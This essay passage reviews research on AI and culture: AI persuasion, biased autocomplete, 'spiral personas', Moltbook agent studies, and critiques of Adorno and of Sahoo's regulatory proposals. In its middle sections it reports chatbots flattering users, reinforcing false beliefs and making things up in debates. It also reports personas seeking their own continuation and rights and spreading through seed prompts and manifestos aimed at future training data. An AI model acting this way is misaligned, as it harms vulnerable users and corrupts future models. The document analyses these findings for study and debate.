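*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. Some of the humans were elite debaters, who helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Still, fewer than half (48 percent) of the people who started out opposed were in favor after talking to AI.

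AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up. These results are a serious problem for the active audience view, since Hall's critical viewer needs time to think of an objection.

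Most of the effect faded, however. When the researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point, which counts against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by learning their individual weaknesses. Neither study can show what happens to people who talk to the same chatbot every day for years.

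AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a study that measures only opinions could miss some of AI's influence. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

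Writing assistants can influence people without seeming to argue with them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an autocomplete tool suggested phrases that favored one side of an issue such as the death penalty. People's opinions moved toward that side, and most people weren't aware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions had more effect than giving people arguments to read.

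In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said of an earlier experiment that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". Hall's viewer can object to a news report because she knows that someone else wrote it, but a person who accepts a suggested phrase has helped to encode the message and may take it for her own opinion. How long such shifts last matters because, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people draft and refine text with AI.

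People may be just as unguarded when they look something up. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results, and those shown an AI summary moved toward its position. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page.

### Which accounts lose ground

The evidence on audiences most weakens Adorno and Horkheimer's picture of a public that the industry has almost completely molded, which Adorno himself had begun to revise. It weakens their argument about who decides what gets made much less. Postman's argument is also less vulnerable, because a lively discussion of *Dallas* is little evidence of whether television can handle a serious political debate. Smythe's argument is hardly affected, because an advertiser can reach a viewer who despises the program as easily as one who loves it.

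Audience research gives mixed support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People who misread, mock and rewrite what they receive are still changing culture as they pass it on, so a large volume of AI-made works would not by itself end their influence. But every study of audiences assumes a human audience. If AI systems made works mainly for one another, people would not be there to misread them, and refusing to watch would have no effect. Writing assistants raise a more immediate problem, because some of the opinions people pass on to each other may have begun as a model's suggestion, even if readers can interpret them as freely as ever.

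## Who benefits from AI-shaped culture

When a model's suggestion changes someone's opinion, the change may help that person, the company that runs the model, an advertiser, or nobody. The older critics all named someone who gained, but in the most extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, every human group loses.

### Profit without command

Adorno and Horkheimer attack monopoly, but they also suggest that the companies producing culture are not in command of it. Immanuel Kant thought that each person's mind sorts raw experience into concepts, and Adorno and Horkheimer say the culture industry now does this sorting for its customers. The studios seem to have planned this, but Adorno and Horkheimer write that the power of society, which "remains irrational", forces it on the studios too. Commercial agencies only process that force, and so they "give an artificial impression of being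 in command".

On this view, a studio head who was tired of formula films couldn't simply stop making them. Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about companies that would rather not replace people. But Adorno and Horkheimer still thought somebody gained. They point to the published incomes of the industry's directors and say that the general tendency of society works through the hidden purposes of company directors. People can profit from something they don't control, so some may still benefit from AI-shaped culture even if nobody steers it.

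### Can the people who pay keep culture useful?

Tom Davidson thinks culture would go on serving at least some people, because people would still be paying for it. Even if AI systems make most songs, stories and arguments and most people lose their wages, he expects the income to go to the owners of the companies and machines, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems could keep those wages low and governments could tax them, so a style that no person wanted would have few buyers.

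Davidson argues that imitation offers a second protection. Some people will fall for addictive or manipulative culture, as some already do on TikTok, but they will visibly do badly and lose money and status. People who choose culture that helps them flourish will gain both, and others will copy them. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He worries more about misaligned AI (systems with aims their developers didn't intend) and about power concentrated in a few people, and guesses that a world where everyone loses power without misaligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either.

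The first protection is weaker than it sounds because people influence what sells in proportion to what they spend. An owner who spends a thousand times as much as a retired teacher has a thousand times her influence. If wages disappear, people without savings will have almost none. Culture could then stop serving most of humanity while still serving the people who pay for it, which Davidson would count as concentrated power.

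Kulveit's reply to the second protection is that power doesn't protect people whose preferences have changed. His examples in the discussion under *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* include people who decide they must merge with AI and end up as puppets, and people who plug themselves into machines that give them constant pleasure. In both cases, people would freely spend their money on what hurts them. He also imagines a culture that gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm.

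An invented example shows where the two disagree. Suppose followers of a belief lose 5 percent of their wealth each year relative to everyone else, and 3 percent of the people who don't hold the belief adopt it each year. If no follower leaves, after a century about 95 percent of people will hold the belief but own about 57 percent of the wealth, and the other 5 percent will own the rest. Now suppose that 5 percent of followers notice the harm each year and leave. The belief then levels off at about 38 percent of people, who own about 26 percent of the wealth.

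Losing money does little to stop this belief. It stops when people notice the harm and leave, but Kulveit claims that captured people won't. Whether they do probably depends on the kind of harm. A drug habit that ruins people within a year is a warning to everyone who knows them. There is no such warning when the harm comes late or everyone adopts a belief together. People may also copy an influencer who got rich by spreading the belief. Even seeing the harm may not be enough to make people leave, since many students who would pay to be rid of TikTok still use it.

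Davidson also expects people to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them of the danger. But he can imagine most people preferring advisers that play it down, which would be the kind of captured preference Kulveit describes.

In Kulveit's own example, however, the British colonizers benefited. The prophecy ruined the Xhosa, and those who survived the famine had to ask for help from the colonizers they had hoped to drive out. For nobody to benefit, a belief would have to take hold in every group that might otherwise gain from it, which is much harder.

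### How to tell who gained

Three outcomes are easy to confuse, because a feed or a chatbot can look the same in all of them while it is spreading.

| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Owners gain | The product or belief spreads while it makes the company money, and the company removes it once it doesn't |
| Users gain | People who go without it, in a randomized experiment, are worse off months later, both in their own judgment and in their health and friendships |
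| Nobody gains | It lasts although users are worse off, its owner loses money and tries to remove it, and no outsider profits |

A case doesn't belong in the last row just because the company and its users both lose, since a political party or a swindler could still gain.

### Spiral personas

The "spiral personas" that Lopez (2025) describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* may be the nearest thing so far to a culture that harms people as it spreads. These are characters that chatbots take on, with a strong interest in spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. The spiralism that a commenter mentioned to Kulveit is their quasi-religious ideology. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o.

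The cases tended to follow the same course. A user reported that a chatbot had "awakened". The pair, which followers call a dyad, then introduced themselves online with a manifesto written by the chatbot. Next, some dyads posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", which store enough about one persona for it to reappear in a new conversation or a different model. Many manifestos were explicitly meant to get spiralism into the training data of future models. By the summer, some users had stopped writing their own posts, and personas were holding long conversations with one another.

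Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. This suggests a seed can bring out the persona without months of encouragement from a devoted user. But anyone who pastes in a seed has asked for the persona, and chatbots usually play the characters people ask for.

It is harder to say how much harm the personas did. Lopez describes many cases as fairly benign and psychosis as the exception, but judges most cases parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. These are one person's judgments from public posts, which leave out anyone who enjoyed a persona or gave it up in private. The strongest predictors were drug use (psychedelics and heavy cannabis), mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, so some of these people might have been struggling anyway.

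### What a parasite would do next

If AI personas are like parasites, biology should help predict what they do. Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the parasite is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms people.

How much harm the pattern does should depend on how it spreads. In a long private relationship, the harm is limited because the pattern lasts only while the user is well enough to keep coming back. It can do more harm if it spreads through public posts, because the user only has to keep posting. If it spreads through training data, the user is no longer needed once the manifesto is online. (Douglas cites research suggesting that the amount of text needed to corrupt a model doesn't grow with the size of its training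 data.) If it passes directly between AI systems, the limit on harm disappears, as in Kulveit's argument.

Douglas makes four predictions:

- Within a year or so, distinct strains should appear, each suited to one way of spreading.
- Behavior that helps a persona spread, such as asking for rights and for its own continuation, should last, while spirals and alchemical symbols could give way to other themes, such as getting rich quickly.
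- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Cases should increasingly be either very mild or severe, with fewer in between, though Douglas is least sure of this.

Douglas also says that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same themes and the same kinds of users, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that mixed several ways of spreading would count against the parasite comparison too.

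As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison. Lopez's 2025 cases fit the theory poorly, because a single dyad could maintain a close relationship, post seeds on Reddit and write manifestos for future models. For the theory to hold, the strains must have separated since then. Researchers could check by collecting posts from mid-2025 and late 2026, removing the dates, and asking readers to sort them by theme, apparent harm and way of spreading. They would also need to count the cases. Douglas warns that if few people are involved, there may have been too few generations for strains to form, so a uniform result alone would be weak evidence against the theory.

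A reply to the post offers a simpler explanation. Vague spiritual writing is common in training data, and some people find it extremely engaging, so a model trained for engagement or approval would learn to produce it for them, without any competition among seeds. Another commenter on *Persona Parasitology* doubts that these personas evolve in a Darwinian way and thinks "economic parasitism" is a much easier trap to fall into. On either view, the company could be the one that gains. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI help, says that people who tested the flattering version of GPT-4o came back to it more often.

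The timing also suggests that OpenAI played a part. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on March 27, 2025 set off the April rise, since the flattering version came out only after the rise had begun. Another possible cause is a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats. OpenAI made both changes, and it later retired GPT-4o despite followers' opposition. If spiralism faded once GPT-4o was gone, it depended on OpenAI. If it kept spreading through the models of companies that were trying to suppress it, and its followers were worse off, it would be much closer to a culture that benefits nobody.

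### Moltbook and its human operators

Spiral personas still need people to post for them. Moltbook, a site modeled on Reddit that opened in January 2026, is meant only for AI agents, so it seems a better place to find culture that AI systems make for one another. Within days, agents had debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity.

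People are involved from the start, though. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that a human operator writes the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, but some leave the agent more freedom than others. The operator also connects the agent to Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

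In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used this schedule to estimate how often people intervened. An agent that only follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours between posts has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of automatic posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

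In 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks, 15.3 percent of the accounts Li could classify looked automatic and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly automatic agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, and the origin of talk about a secret language was unclear.

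The method probably overstates human prompting. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random about one time in ten would score about 0.95 without any human prompting, and an outage or a change in the checklist could push the score above 1. Li also couldn't classify the 82 percent of authors who had posted fewer than five times. In an earlier version of the paper, the content of posts and details about the agents' owners agreed with the timing, but that agreement disappeared with more data. Li's main remaining check is a shutdown after which every agent needed new login credentials, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the human-influenced or the automatic agents came back first.

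Ning Li also collects more convincing evidence. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and reporters found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all on one day. The share of promotional posts rose from 20 to 28 percent after the shutdown, and a joke cryptocurrency rose 1,800 percent amid the excitement. The people most likely to have benefited in those weeks were those with something to sell, provided they sold it in time.

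### Did the agents influence one another?

Even if people started the famous themes, agents could still have developed their own culture by adopting one another's ideas. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They compared the posts an agent wrote before and after it commented on someone else's post, to see whether its writing became closer to that post in meaning or wording. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison using random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. Commenting made no measurable difference.

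They also checked whether agents moved toward their own most popular posts and away from their least popular. The agents did so no more than if the votes had been shuffled at random. No agent stayed influential for long.

This counts against the idea that putting many agents together is enough to produce a shared culture. But the method measures the overall drift of an agent's writing, so it could miss a single catchphrase that spread widely while the rest of the writing stayed the same.

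*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of influence among 129,773 agents. Agents posted more after one of their posts got many upvotes, and their later posts matched their stated personalities less closely. Early conflict in a thread also made later conflict more likely. Some of this is compatible with the null results, since an agent can post more without imitating anyone, and can depart from its stated personality without becoming more like other agents. Conflict within one thread is also weaker evidence of culture than a habit that agents carry into their next conversation.

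De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analyzed more than 4 million Moltbook posts and found that attention follows some of the same statistical patterns as on human sites, with a few posts getting most of it and interest fading over time. These overall patterns make Moltbook look like a society, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found little back-and-forth between individual agents: 91.4 percent of authors never returned to discussions they had started, and only 3.3 percent of interactions went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms.

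Moltbook's operators, by contrast, had a great deal of influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instructions to identify six changes over 40 days. A new limit on posting changed the agents' behavior immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the operators made it a step in the checklist. On this evidence, the operators influence Moltbook's culture more than the agents do. In that respect, Moltbook is closer to Adorno and Horkheimer's radio network than to a culture without owners.

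Moltbook could still affect culture elsewhere if AI companies train models on it. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, trained a language model on about 232,000 of its posts. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 percent to as low as 18.7 percent. Training on the same amount of Reddit data lowered the score to about 21 percent, so most of the drop came from something the two sites have in common. The test measured only truthfulness, so it could not detect whether the model had picked up ideas specific to Moltbook, such as Crustafarianism.

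## The charge of elitism and paternalism

Saying that a culture benefits nobody requires some judgment of what is good for people. Critics of mass culture make that judgment, and their opponents say they have no right to. The charge of elitism is that the critics mistake their own taste for a standard everyone should meet. The charge of paternalism is that they override what people choose for themselves. Each charge needs its own answer, because someone can look down on popular films without wanting to restrict them, or want to ration films without having any opinion about them.

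### Adorno's ear for jazz

In *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), the sociologist Herbert Gans divided Americans into groups whose tastes depended heavily on education and income. He granted that high culture might be better in the abstract, but thought it unfair to expect people to choose it without the schooling it requires. Pierre Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979) drew on a survey of more than 1,200 people in France. University teachers were far more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while the workers favored Strauss's *Blue Danube*. Bourdieu went further than Gans, arguing that cultivated taste helps people set themselves apart from those of lower social standing. The philosopher Noël Carroll, in *A Philosophy of Mass Art* (1998), objects that formulaic art doesn't make its audience passive. The reader of a detective story knows the detective will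 catch someone but still has to weigh the suspects.

Critics who accuse Adorno of elitism most often cite his essays on jazz. Witkin (2000), in *Why Did Adorno "Hate" Jazz?*, lists what has offended readers: Adorno denied that jazz was black music with African roots, denied that its players really improvised, and announced its death in 1933. The historian Eric Hobsbawm said Adorno had written "some of the stupidest pages ever written about jazz". Marshall, in *The Philosophy of Jazz, Popular Music and Art*, writes that on Adorno's view the difference between Louis Armstrong and Thelonious Monk matters no more than colored sparkles in a detergent.

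Adorno's defenders, including Morgan, usually reply that he was writing about commercial dance music. New Left Review's *Basic Assumptions & Background* also points to his concentration on swing, but as a criticism. Witkin doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse. Adorno wrote his main essay on jazz while studying at Oxford in the 1930s, when students played jazz records on the river and a department store served morning coffee to "Mood Indigo". He then spent years in the United States and lived until 1969, but his verdict hardly changed. He also never analyzed particular works of jazz, as he did when he wrote about modern composers.

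Witkin thinks principle explains Adorno's hostility to jazz better than taste does. Adorno wanted the parts of a piece of music to change one another as it unfolded, as free people would in a good society, so that nobody could predict how it would continue. He heard jazz as a fixed beat with decorations on top, and took it as an image of individuals being forced to conform.

That is more of a reason than snobs usually give, but other people have applied much the same standard and reached the opposite verdict on jazz. Okiji (2015) argues that jazz musicians keep their individuality while making something together, which Adorno found only in the Austro-German tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aesthetics of Popular Music* reports a related reply from Theodore Gracyk and others, that Charlie Parker and John Coltrane made commercial recordings that were also independent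 and challenging. Somebody still has to listen and decide whether a piece satisfies Adorno's principle, and he trusted his own judgment too much.

### Blaming the system

Adorno answers the charge by saying that he was criticizing the industry, not its audience. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, he mentions American film producers who said their pictures had to suit eleven-year-olds, and replies that the producers would like to turn adults into eleven-year-olds. He argues that the industry turns people into masses and then despises them for it.

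Adorno and Horkheimer also do not condemn light entertainment as such. They argue that serious art had achieved its purity by excluding the lower classes, and that people worn out by work had reason to be glad of distraction. They even allow that a housewife could find a few hours' refuge in a dark cinema. Adorno criticized concertgoers too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought almost everything that passed for art music was just as bad, and that most of its audience approved of what sounded familiar.

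This clears him of despising ordinary people, but it doesn't answer Gans. The case against the system still depends on the premise that its products are bad. If the songs are good, a company that has taught millions of people to like them has done those people a favor. The attention critics are less vulnerable to this objection, because people can regret an evening on TikTok by their own standards.

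Tyler Cowen makes the case against overriding people's choices. In *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998), he argues that markets have been good for art, because wealth frees artists from depending on one patron and a large market can support minority tastes. He thinks pessimists compare the best of the past, which is what people remember, with everything on sale today.

People's choices are good evidence of what they want, but they can mislead. The students who would pay to have TikTok shut down for everyone use it themselves, so in their case the users want their own choices overridden. Adorno had no power to override anyone's choices, and readers who disagreed with his essays could ignore them. Paternalism has much higher stakes when a government acts on the criticism, so the charge is more serious for the rules that Sahoo proposes than for anything Adorno wrote.

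### When approval stops counting as evidence

Adorno and Horkheimer rejected the public's approval as an excuse for the culture industry, because they thought the industry had helped produce that approval. Sahoo makes a similar argument about AI. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes the preferences they would use to recognize a cultural loss, so a harmful change may feel like a change in what they want. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public comments are not enough to protect people.

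If this is right, people's consent isn't evidence of whether their culture serves them well. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI has captured a population's preferences and a 50 percent chance that the population's culture serves it well. If 90 percent of people would say they were content in either case, finding that 90 percent say so should not change her estimates. But for the same reason, she can't treat their contentment as a sign of capture.

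She also can't treat both complaints and contentment as signs of capture. Say she expects widespread complaints with a probability of 20 percent, and would raise her estimate of capture to 70 percent if she heard them. Then hearing none has to lower it to

(0.5 − 0.2 × 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.45

A critic whose estimate goes up whatever people say has made a mistake in arithmetic.

Sahoo's definition adds to the difficulty because it counts a process as memetic capture only if people can no longer recognize what is happening. Widespread complaints about AI-made culture would therefore show that capture was incomplete, but a lack of complaints would not settle whether it had occurred. The rest of the definition is easier to test. Researchers can measure, without asking anyone's opinion, how far AI systems have replaced people in making and selecting culture. To find out whether culture has stopped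 serving people, they need evidence that doesn't come only from people still immersed in it.

An experiment could help test whether AI companions capture their users' preferences. Researchers could recruit several thousand regular users, pay a random half to give up their companions for six months, and help that half find human company in the meantime. If the companions had captured their preferences, many of those who stopped should come to regret their earlier use, while those who carried on should not. If most of those who stopped went back gladly, and their health and friendships were no better for the break, that would count against capture. Critics would have to agree beforehand that six months was long enough, because otherwise they could dismiss such a result by saying that the companions' influence hadn't worn off.

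Adorno came to accept this sort of correction. He called his expectations about the royal wedding "too simplistic", and the study that contradicted them a textbook example of research correcting theory. In "Transparencies on Film", he warns that critics who study production but not audiences are too sure that the industry's products match what people want. He also says there that people want their consciousness to change but don't admit it, a claim no survey could refute. But he and Horkheimer also thought that people bought the industry's products "even though they see through them". That makes their account easier to test than Sahoo's, since an interviewer can ask people about doubts they already have.

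### Readers who prefer the machine

In blind tests, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a well-known one in 2024, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They showed ordinary readers poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the present, alongside imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and on average rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred the imitations because they were easier to understand.

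An elitist could reply that these readers didn't know much about poetry. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, tested a similar reply with prose. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American writing programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words, and gave AI models the same task. The writers, who never judged their own passages, and 131 other readers then compared pairs of passages blind. The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written.

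| How the AI learned the author's style | Expert judges | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples in the prompt | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| From extra training on the author's complete works | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The first row supports the elitist view. The experts objected to faults such as clichés and overwriting, while the other readers mostly favored passages that were easy to follow. One of these other readers, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, though Wallace was famous for long sentences. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the other readers did. Bourdieu would point out that people who trained in similar programs might agree anyway.

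The second row counts against the hope that trained taste would always favor human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found the same reversal among 516 general readers, and put the median cost of the extra training at $81 per author. However, the passages were short, and the judges compared the AI with human writers imitating acclaimed authors, not with the authors themselves.

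Longer texts give a different result. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers read about 30 pages of recent novels in both a published human translation and an AI one. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, a difference that could be chance. When they compared short chunks side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68 percent), which was statistically significant. Yet they correctly identified the full AI version only 17 times out of 30, and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human.

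That last tendency may be prejudice, but caring about who wrote something isn't always irrational. A letter from a friend is worth more than the same words from a machine because it shows that the friend thought about you. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told writers that they had preferred AI passages, some began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its polish. The change may have been self-serving, but learning what they had preferred also gave them a reason to reconsider their standards.

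Readers who enjoy an AI story may lose nothing at the time, but they could lose something later. The most successful model learned from authors' complete works. If its imitations put new authors out of business, readers will miss books they would have liked, including books that later models could have imitated.

Readers could also lose if machines made the choice. Ferstler and colleagues tried several automatic measures of quality, including AI judges, and all favored the AI translations. A publisher that relied on such a measure would tend to pick the version readers liked less. This is a loss by the readers' own preferences, so nobody has to defer to a critic to call it one. It is also a small example of AI selecting culture differently than its audience would.

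### Survival and control instead of taste

Kulveit and colleagues don't need to claim that works made by AI are bad. In their worst case, a culture persists while it ruins the people who live in it, and recognizing harm such as the starvation of the Xhosa doesn't require good taste. This argument avoids the charge of elitism but applies to few actual cases, since an AI love song, for example, doesn't kill anyone. Even survival doesn't settle every question about how people should live, since most of us think mountaineers may risk their lives for something they value.

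Criticism based on loss of control applies to many more cases, but it can still reflect the critic's own preferences. Some people care about shaping their culture, while others just want something good to listen to after work. Telling the second group that they ought to care would also be paternalistic.

A better reason to value control is that it lets people correct their mistakes. Someone who loves AI music today may be tired of it in ten years, and will then need musicians, places to hear them, and a way to find songs without a model choosing them. This reason applies whatever a person's taste, because anyone can be wrong about what they will want. It justifies preserving alternatives, perhaps with public money, but not stopping anyone from listening to AI songs now.

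### Sahoo's index and assemblies

A standard based on what people endorse on reflection lets them judge for themselves, but someone must decide how much reflection is enough. Marcuse held that people must judge their own needs but weren't yet free enough to do it, which in practice left that judgment to the critic. Sahoo's framework instead uses an index to measure how much influence people have over culture and lets citizens' assemblies decide what to do about it.

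The index avoids elitism in one sense, because its measures of human involvement ignore quality. A hateful song by a person raises the human share and a lovely lullaby by an AI lowers it. But the index does favor human involvement for its own sake, and its formulas can mislead. The measure of participation is

time with people / (time with people + time with AI)

A woman who talks to friends for three hours a day scores 1. If she adds an hour with an AI language tutor, her score falls to 0.75, even though she sees her friends as much as before. A man who spends an hour and a half with people and half an hour with a chatbot also scores 0.75, but he has half as much human company as she does. Regulators would need to see the hours themselves to tell these two cases apart.

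The diversity measure divides the entropy of AI-made culture by that of the human culture around it, up to a maximum of 1. If the AI figure is 1.5 bits and the human figure is 3, the score is 0.5. If human culture then narrows to 2 bits, the score rises to 0.75, though AI-made culture is no more diverse than before. Sahoo recognizes that a shrinking human baseline would be a problem and wants assemblies to recalibrate the minimum score.

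The assemblies would be permanent, with rotating members chosen by lottery to represent different cultural communities, ages, regions and economic positions. Independent advisers would support them. The assemblies would set the weights in the index and issue mandates that regulators must follow. Developers would need approval before releasing a new class of AI cultural application, and would have to show that it was culturally safe.

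If AI can capture preferences without people noticing, as Sahoo's argument about self-concealment holds, it can capture the members' preferences too. Sahoo answers that members should rule on new applications before those applications have had time to change anyone. But Sahoo also blames recommendation algorithms for reshaping politics since the 2010s, so members would arrive with preferences those algorithms had already influenced. If good advice and time to deliberate can overcome that influence, then it is not completely concealed, and other citizens could overcome it in the same way.

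The power to approve new kinds of culture in advance is the most dangerous part of the plan. Critics in eighteenth-century England accused novels of corrupting young women, and an assembly with this power might well have kept novels off the market. Measuring diversity would also require officially classifying AI works by the values they express. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could use that classification to find them, or could call a politically inconvenient new chatbot an unapproved class of application. Sahoo would let courts review the mandates to protect fundamental rights, and warns that organized interests could capture the assemblies. Courts offer protection only where they are independent, and even there a ban could last for years before a judge overturned it.

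Advisory assemblies would be safer. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly could only recommend changing the country's abortion law, and the public decided in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI and culture could work the same way and publish its reasons, along with the separate figures behind the index. Rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which Sahoo also proposes, give the state far less power over what anyone may say.

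An assembly might also review the evidence and decide it wants more AI-made culture. Sahoo accepts that the framework would have to respect that choice, even if the index fell, while keeping open the option to change course. The concession is sensible, but it means people's approval can count as evidence after all, provided they have had the time, information and alternatives to judge for themselves.
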